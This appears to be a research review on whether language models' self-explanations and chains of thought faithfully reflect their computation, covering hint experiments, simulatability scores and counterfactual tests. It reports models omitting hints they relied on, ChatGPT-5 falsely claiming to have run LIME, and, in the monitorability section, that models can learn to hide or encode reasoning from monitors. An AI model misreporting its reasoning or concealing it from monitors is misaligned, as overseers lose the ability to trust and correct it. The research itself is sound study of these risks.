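The case against explanations written after the answer is stronger still. Sarkar objects that such an explanation is new text with no special access to the original computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a clear example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path in the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method people learn at school and a plausible account, but it doesn't describe what the network did.

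If the model had written those same sentences *before* its answer, they might have been true, because it could have used "carry the 1" from the context to compute the tens digit.

### When a problem needs written reasoning

One reply to these findings is that sufficiently difficult problems require the model to do part of its computation in the text. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do before writing the next token. Later tokens can build on results already written down, so the model can complete calculations that are too long for a single pass.

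*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to separate chain of thought as rationalization from chain of thought as computation. The hint experiments mostly concern rationalization. A model can copy an answer from a professor's remark without writing out any steps, so it can leave the remark out. Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier experiments of this kind but made the hidden behavior hard enough that the model had to reason through it, and the reasoning then appeared in the text. Models could learn to conceal it, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against a monitor.

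This also explains why Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of two question sets. A hint makes a hard question easy. The harder the question, the more work the model avoids by using the hint, and none of that work has to appear in the trace. The result therefore need not contradict the claim that difficulty makes reasoning visible.

Even for hard problems, the argument shows only that the text must carry some of the computation. The rest could happen inside the model without appearing in the text, and a trace that contains the necessary intermediate results could also contain many sentences that don't affect the answer. A model could also, in principle, record those results in a form that people can't read.

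It also applies only to problems that are hard for the particular model, and which problems are hard has changed. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, the version before later training, has lower perplexity and so predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and points to reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its internal vectors through the same layers more than once, so it can do more steps in a row before it has to write anything.

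The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports a similar trend. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did mathematics in AISI's tests without written working, solving problems that would take a strong student several times as long as any that earlier models had solved this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some weakened faster than the researchers had expected. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, had recommended monitoring chains of thought but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

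These results weaken the argument from necessity, because for a growing range of problems, difficulty no longer proves that the answer came through the text. But they don't show that current models ignore their traces. A person who can do a sum in their head may still work it out on paper and copy the result from there.

Training can also improve chains of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The method needs no correct labels and no monitor to train against. In models whose chains of thought had not been deliberately degraded, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. The reward alone doesn't ensure this relevance, because a text can be informative about an answer without having affected it.

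### One model, more than one type

The experiments give little reason to assign a whole model to one arrangement. Lanham and colleagues' model wrote its reasoning first on all eight tasks, but the reasoning affected its answers far more for algebra than for science. In their tests on addition problems of varying length, the answers with and without reasoning agreed more often for larger models and easier problems.

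The hamburger question and a long calculation show how this might look in a single model:

| | Hamburger question | Calculation too long to do in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the text | Reasons, then answer | Steps, then answer |
| Likely result without the reasoning | Still "have fun" | A wrong number |
| Likely result after altering a step | Still "have fun" | A number that follows from the altered step |
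| Arrangement in effect | Close to predict-then-explain | Explain-then-predict |

The type of explanation can change even when the question stays the same. If someone adds an answer key to the calculation, the model may copy the number and write steps that lead to it. The text would look much as before, but the answer would no longer depend on the steps. A more capable model might do the whole calculation internally and write the steps only because its training encourages them.

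Classifying a particular answer therefore requires testing that answer, and a chain of thought that passes one test may fail another. Sun and colleagues trained models to improve on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether they also improved on others. Gains on one measure based on editing the text did not consistently carry over to other measures of that kind. Measures based on editing were linked to those based on unlearning, but the link was asymmetric.

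## Do a model's own explanations help predict it better than outside ones?

A good explanation of one answer should help people predict the same model's other answers. If a model cites low grades when it rejects an applicant, a reader should be able to guess what it would do with a similar applicant who has high grades. Experiments with planted hints don't measure whether explanations help people make such predictions. They also work only on models that follow the hints, which newer models do less and less.

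*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* directly tests whether a model's own explanations help predict it better than explanations from other models. They did, but only by a small margin. In a different kind of test, methods that explain a model by experimenting on it did clearly better than the model's own account.

### How much an explanation adds

The measure is called normalized simulatability gain (NSG). It needs a reference model, whose explanations the researchers want to assess, and a predictor, which is another language model that stands in for a reader:

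1. The reference model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The predictor receives the question, the answer and a second, similar question. It predicts how the reference model will answer the second question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction again with the explanation added.
4. The reference model answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

The score compares the gain in accuracy with the largest gain that was possible:

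NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% of the time with them. It gained 10 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 10/30, or about 0.33, meaning the explanations removed a third of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. If the predictor had started at 90%, a gain of only 3 points would have given an NSG of 0.30, so the measure becomes unstable when predictions are already accurate.

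Leakage matters less here than it did for leakage-adjusted simulatability. The predictor already has the first answer, so an explanation that reveals it adds no information.

The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. In six of them, the model reads a short description of a person, such as a patient, an employee or a bank customer, and predicts something about them, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The two people in a pair differ in at most two features. The researchers took both from the same table of records, because creating one by editing the other's record can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, asks what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die either way.

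They tested 18 reference models and averaged the results over five predictors. Five of the 18 show the range:

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

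Explanations from all 18 models helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. In the Qwen 3 family, scores rose with each increase in model size. The proprietary models showed no such trend. A model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest score.

NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models made predictions significantly worse, and Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%.

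Part of the overall gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they too often predicted that a different question would get a different answer. When the reference model's answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points of accuracy from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

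The researchers also randomized whether the reference model had to give its answer or its explanation first. They don't report results separately for the two orders, so the scores can't show whether predict-then-explain or explain-then-predict works better. Reasoning models produce a trace before both the answer and the explanation, whichever order is used. With the Qwen 3 models, the researchers gave predictors either the trace or the explanation written for the user. The explanation helped more, although the traces were over five times as long on average.

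### Reasons from another model

An explanation that lists several reasons for an answer might make a predictor expect the same answer again, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family, using only predictors from outside the explaining model's family.

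| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict it better than other models' explanations did. This includes Gemma 3, whose models write no reasoning trace, so the advantage can't come only from a trace that other models never saw. But the advantage is small, since other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the same benefit. The predictors were already right about 70% of the time, so an advantage of three points in NSG amounts to about one more correct prediction in a hundred.

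One case shows where the advantage comes from. An employee with an entry-level sales job and a low salary has been with the company for less than two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In a second question, she has a higher degree and has been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about the second answer when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

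The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. A simpler account would also fit this case. If GPT-5.2 learned in training that new employees tend to quit, that association could shape both its answer and its explanation, without the model examining how it reached the answer. The explanation would still help a reader predict what the model will do.

The comparison is also weak evidence about outsiders who study a model, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had no information about how the reference model behaved elsewhere. The researchers' claim that external explanation methods cannot replicate the advantage of self-knowledge therefore goes beyond what they tested.

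### Explanations that misled every predictor

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Across the ten models with reported figures, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and it was near 7% for most of the larger models. An explanation can meet this definition even if the predictors would have been wrong without it, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

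In one of the car dilemmas, the car can continue into a barrier and kill the two male doctors, male executive and other man inside it, or it can swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude appealed to a principle against actively causing direct harm to others, and GPT-5.2 argued that a car should generally keep to its path instead of swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve, which again killed the men. A reader who believed either model's explanation would have predicted that it would continue again.

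In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, citing mainly her job as an executive. It reversed its prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed at once, the case doesn't show which one mattered. Across the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers therefore think that most failures occur because it is hard to describe how the important features work together, not because the explanations hide social bias.

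### Methods that experiment on the model

An outsider can also explain a model by changing its input many times and recording how the output changes, as LIME does. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared such methods with self-explanations on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. One record might list a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750.

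They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to give an answer together with two kinds of explanation. One was a set of importance scores, such as 0.8 for "D850" and 0.1 for "Full-frame". The other was a counterfactual, meaning a changed version of the input that would reverse the answer, such as the same records with "D850" changed to "D750". The post-hoc methods produced the same kinds of explanation by querying the model:

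- LEMON adapts LIME to pairs of records.
- CERTA copies values from a third record into one of the pair until the answer flips, and counts which values made the difference.
- MINUN searches for the shortest series of edits that flips the answer.

To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring features in steps of 10%, up to 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records. If the scores are faithful, performance should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. To test the counterfactuals, they gave the model the changed records and counted how often its answer flipped.

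| | Self-explanations | Methods that query the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for whole fields (area, lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Scores for single words (area, lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals for whole fields (share that flipped the answer) | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |

These tests repeat the kind of experiment that produced the post-hoc explanations, so they favor the post-hoc methods. CERTA's counterfactuals flipped the answer every time, but CERTA finds them by changing records until the answer flips. Still, someone who wants to know which fields an answer depends on needs the result of such an experiment.

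The self-explanations were also unstable. The feature rankings a model gave under different prompt styles often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The researchers then asked each model 20 times how it had computed its scores. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb based on which fields agreed, and wrote that it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, but some of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama described different procedures for different records.

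A drawback of the post-hoc methods is that they must call the model again for every altered record. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, ELLMER, which collects the top features from self-explanations under three prompts, keeps those that appear most often, and runs a post-hoc method only on these. ELLMER did almost as well as the full methods and used far fewer tokens. This suggests that self-explanations are useful for choosing which features to test. But when ELLMER works with whole fields, it keeps at least half of them, so the self-explanations don't have to be very precise.

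Two studies of ordinary text classification also found that self-explanations fell short. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), then extended the work to three tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters in *Mind the Gap* (2025). The models either picked out the important words in the input or wrote a counterfactual. Both kinds largely agreed with human judgment but didn't fully follow the model's decision process. The researchers describe the selected words as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

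The counterfactuals did not always change the model's prediction either, but this is easy to check and fix. Randl and colleagues had the model write several varied candidates and kept those that changed the prediction. This was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a widely used method that calculates importance scores from many altered inputs.

### Can a model say what would change its answer?

A counterfactual that changes the model's answer can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a model predicts a price above $1.5 million for a certain kind of house once its area reaches 4,000 square feet, and a user asks how large a 3,000-square-foot house would need to be to get that prediction. The ideal reply is "It would need 4,000 square feet." A 10,000-square-foot house would also get that prediction, but replying "It would need 10,000" reveals little about where the prediction changes. "It would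 need 3,200" is false because the prediction would not change at that size.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both kinds of failure. They made three small tasks about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each, and had seven models predict the outcome for every possible combination of values. This showed exactly where each model's predictions changed. They could then compute how far a counterfactual overshot:

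excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x**)

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the model's counterfactual, and *x** is the nearest input for which the model actually gives the other prediction. The distance *d* is scaled so that the two most different inputs in the dataset are 1 apart.

| Average over the seven models | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest possible change |
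|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that flipped the prediction (income task) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Counterfactuals that matched a nearest one (all three tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

Without an instruction to keep changes small, the models made larger changes than they needed to flip their predictions. OpenAI's o3 flipped its prediction every time, but its average excess distance was 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to raise a house's predicted price, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip their predictions. In a check with Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so an unstable decision boundary doesn't explain the failures.

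Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models often struggled to write counterfactuals, and that their predictions often disagreed with the counterfactuals they did write.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found more favorable results on film reviews and e-SNLI sentence pairs. Across ten models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the share of counterfactuals that flipped the prediction rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edited texts mostly stayed close to the originals. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

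The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Changing "great" to "terrible" in a film review would flip almost any sentiment classifier, so a model can succeed by using what it knows about language, without knowing anything particular about itself. General knowledge helps less in finding the blood pressure at which one particular model starts to predict heart disease.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model name the key evidence before it edited the text. The edits were then smaller, and more of them fell on words that people had highlighted, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits flipped the prediction less often, which made the explanations less faithful.

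### Do the findings conflict?

The studies ask a model for different things, and they compare its explanations with different alternatives:

| | What the explanation has to do | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Help a predictor with similar questions | No explanation, or another model's reasons for the same answer |
| Teofili and colleagues | Identify the features whose removal hurts performance, or a change that flips the answer | Methods that query the model many times |
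| Mayne and colleagues | Flip the prediction with the smallest possible change | The true nearest change |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Flip the prediction with a small edit to the evidence people highlighted | Other model sizes and prompts |

Most of the results are compatible. A model that cites high blood pressure as a reason for predicting heart disease gives a reader useful information, even if it can't state the value at which its prediction would change. The tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* don't require that value, because they sort numbers into broad categories such as "normal" and "high". Explanations also improved predictions only on average, and predictors who had them were still wrong about GPT-5.2 in 18% of cases.

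The findings conflict more directly on whether outside explanations can match a model's own. On present evidence, a model's own reasons are slightly more useful than those of another model that agreed with it, and less reliable than the results of experiments on the model. Neither study included the other's comparison. Researchers could connect the two by giving predictors CERTA's or LEMON's scores in place of the model's reasons and measuring NSG.

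### Training a model to mention what mattered

Ordinary training may already improve self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tracked NSG through the development of the Olmo 3 models and found that it rose during the later stages, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. This result comes from only one model family.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) trained directly for faithfulness, with the goal that a model should mention a factor if and only if it changed the model's decision. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention "secretly".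 If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't. Let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, and 0 otherwise

The model receives the altered question with its answer already attached and writes only the explanation. Because the answer comes first (predict-then-explain), the training can only make the explanation a better report of what affected the answer. The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and the training algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average.

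The insertion changed the answer in half of the cases. A model that always mentioned it, or never did, would therefore earn an average reward of only 0.5. The researchers evaluated the models by the correlation between *I* and *M*, which they call Phi-CCT. Suppose that a model mentions 80 of 100 insertions that mattered and 20 of 100 that didn't. The correlation is then

(80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 0.6

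Before training, the scores were near zero. Training raised the scores on inserted words to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper gives 0.664 and 0.607. But it gives the same two figures for a separate experiment, in which the models learned only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, so the figures may be a mistake in one of the two places.

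In the yes-or-no experiment, Llama's score for detecting influential words rose from −0.013 to 0.537. Its explanations still didn't mention those words, so a model can learn to recognize what changed its answer without learning to report it.

Training also improved explanations on held-out datasets, but it transferred weakly between types of insertion. Llama models trained on random words scored 0.178 on hints, but training on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. They didn't copy more of the question, although doing so would have been an easy way to earn the reward.

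The researchers determined which insertions mattered by testing the model before training. Training may then have changed its decisions, and they acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from the decisions changing to match the old labels. The reward also depends only on whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so a model could mention "secretly", give a false account of how the word affected its answer, and still receive the full reward.

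### Do tests that alter the input suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests of this kind are unsuitable for self-explanations. Most of these tests alter the input and check whether the output changes. The tests rest on the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think language models break all three. A language model can give different answers and explanations on two runs with the same input, so a single run proves little about its reasoning. Removing a comma can change its answer, so inputs that look the same to people may not be similar for the model. Its answer may also depend on what it learned in training rather than on the input. For example, some models still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is removed, which undermines the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently.

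They add that altered text can be unnatural enough to make a model refuse to answer. Model-written text can also contain hidden patterns that a model responds to, including signs of its own style.

The objection about independent parts is the least convincing. If the explanation is that certain words determined the answer, but the answer stays the same without them, this is some evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say.

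The remaining objections affect the studies to different degrees. The objection about unnatural text applies most to Teofili and colleagues, because they removed up to 90% of a record's features, though they repeated each experiment five times and found little variation. In the studies by Kalyvas and colleagues and by Randl and colleagues, models judged text they had written themselves, so signs of a model's own style could have influenced the results. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by keeping every counterfactual in a fixed template, and they checked many rewordings.

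Sensitivity to small changes is a particular problem for Cheah and colleagues' random words. If almost any extra word could have flipped an answer, then "secretly" did change it, but perhaps not because of its meaning. An explanation that attributes the change to the word's meaning would earn the reward but mislead the reader.

Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion. NSG avoids some of these problems because most of its second questions describe realistic people, but random variation affects it because each reference model answered each question only once. To estimate how much, the researchers ran two models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' own explanations, the predictors reached 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall from 100% was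 not due to chance.
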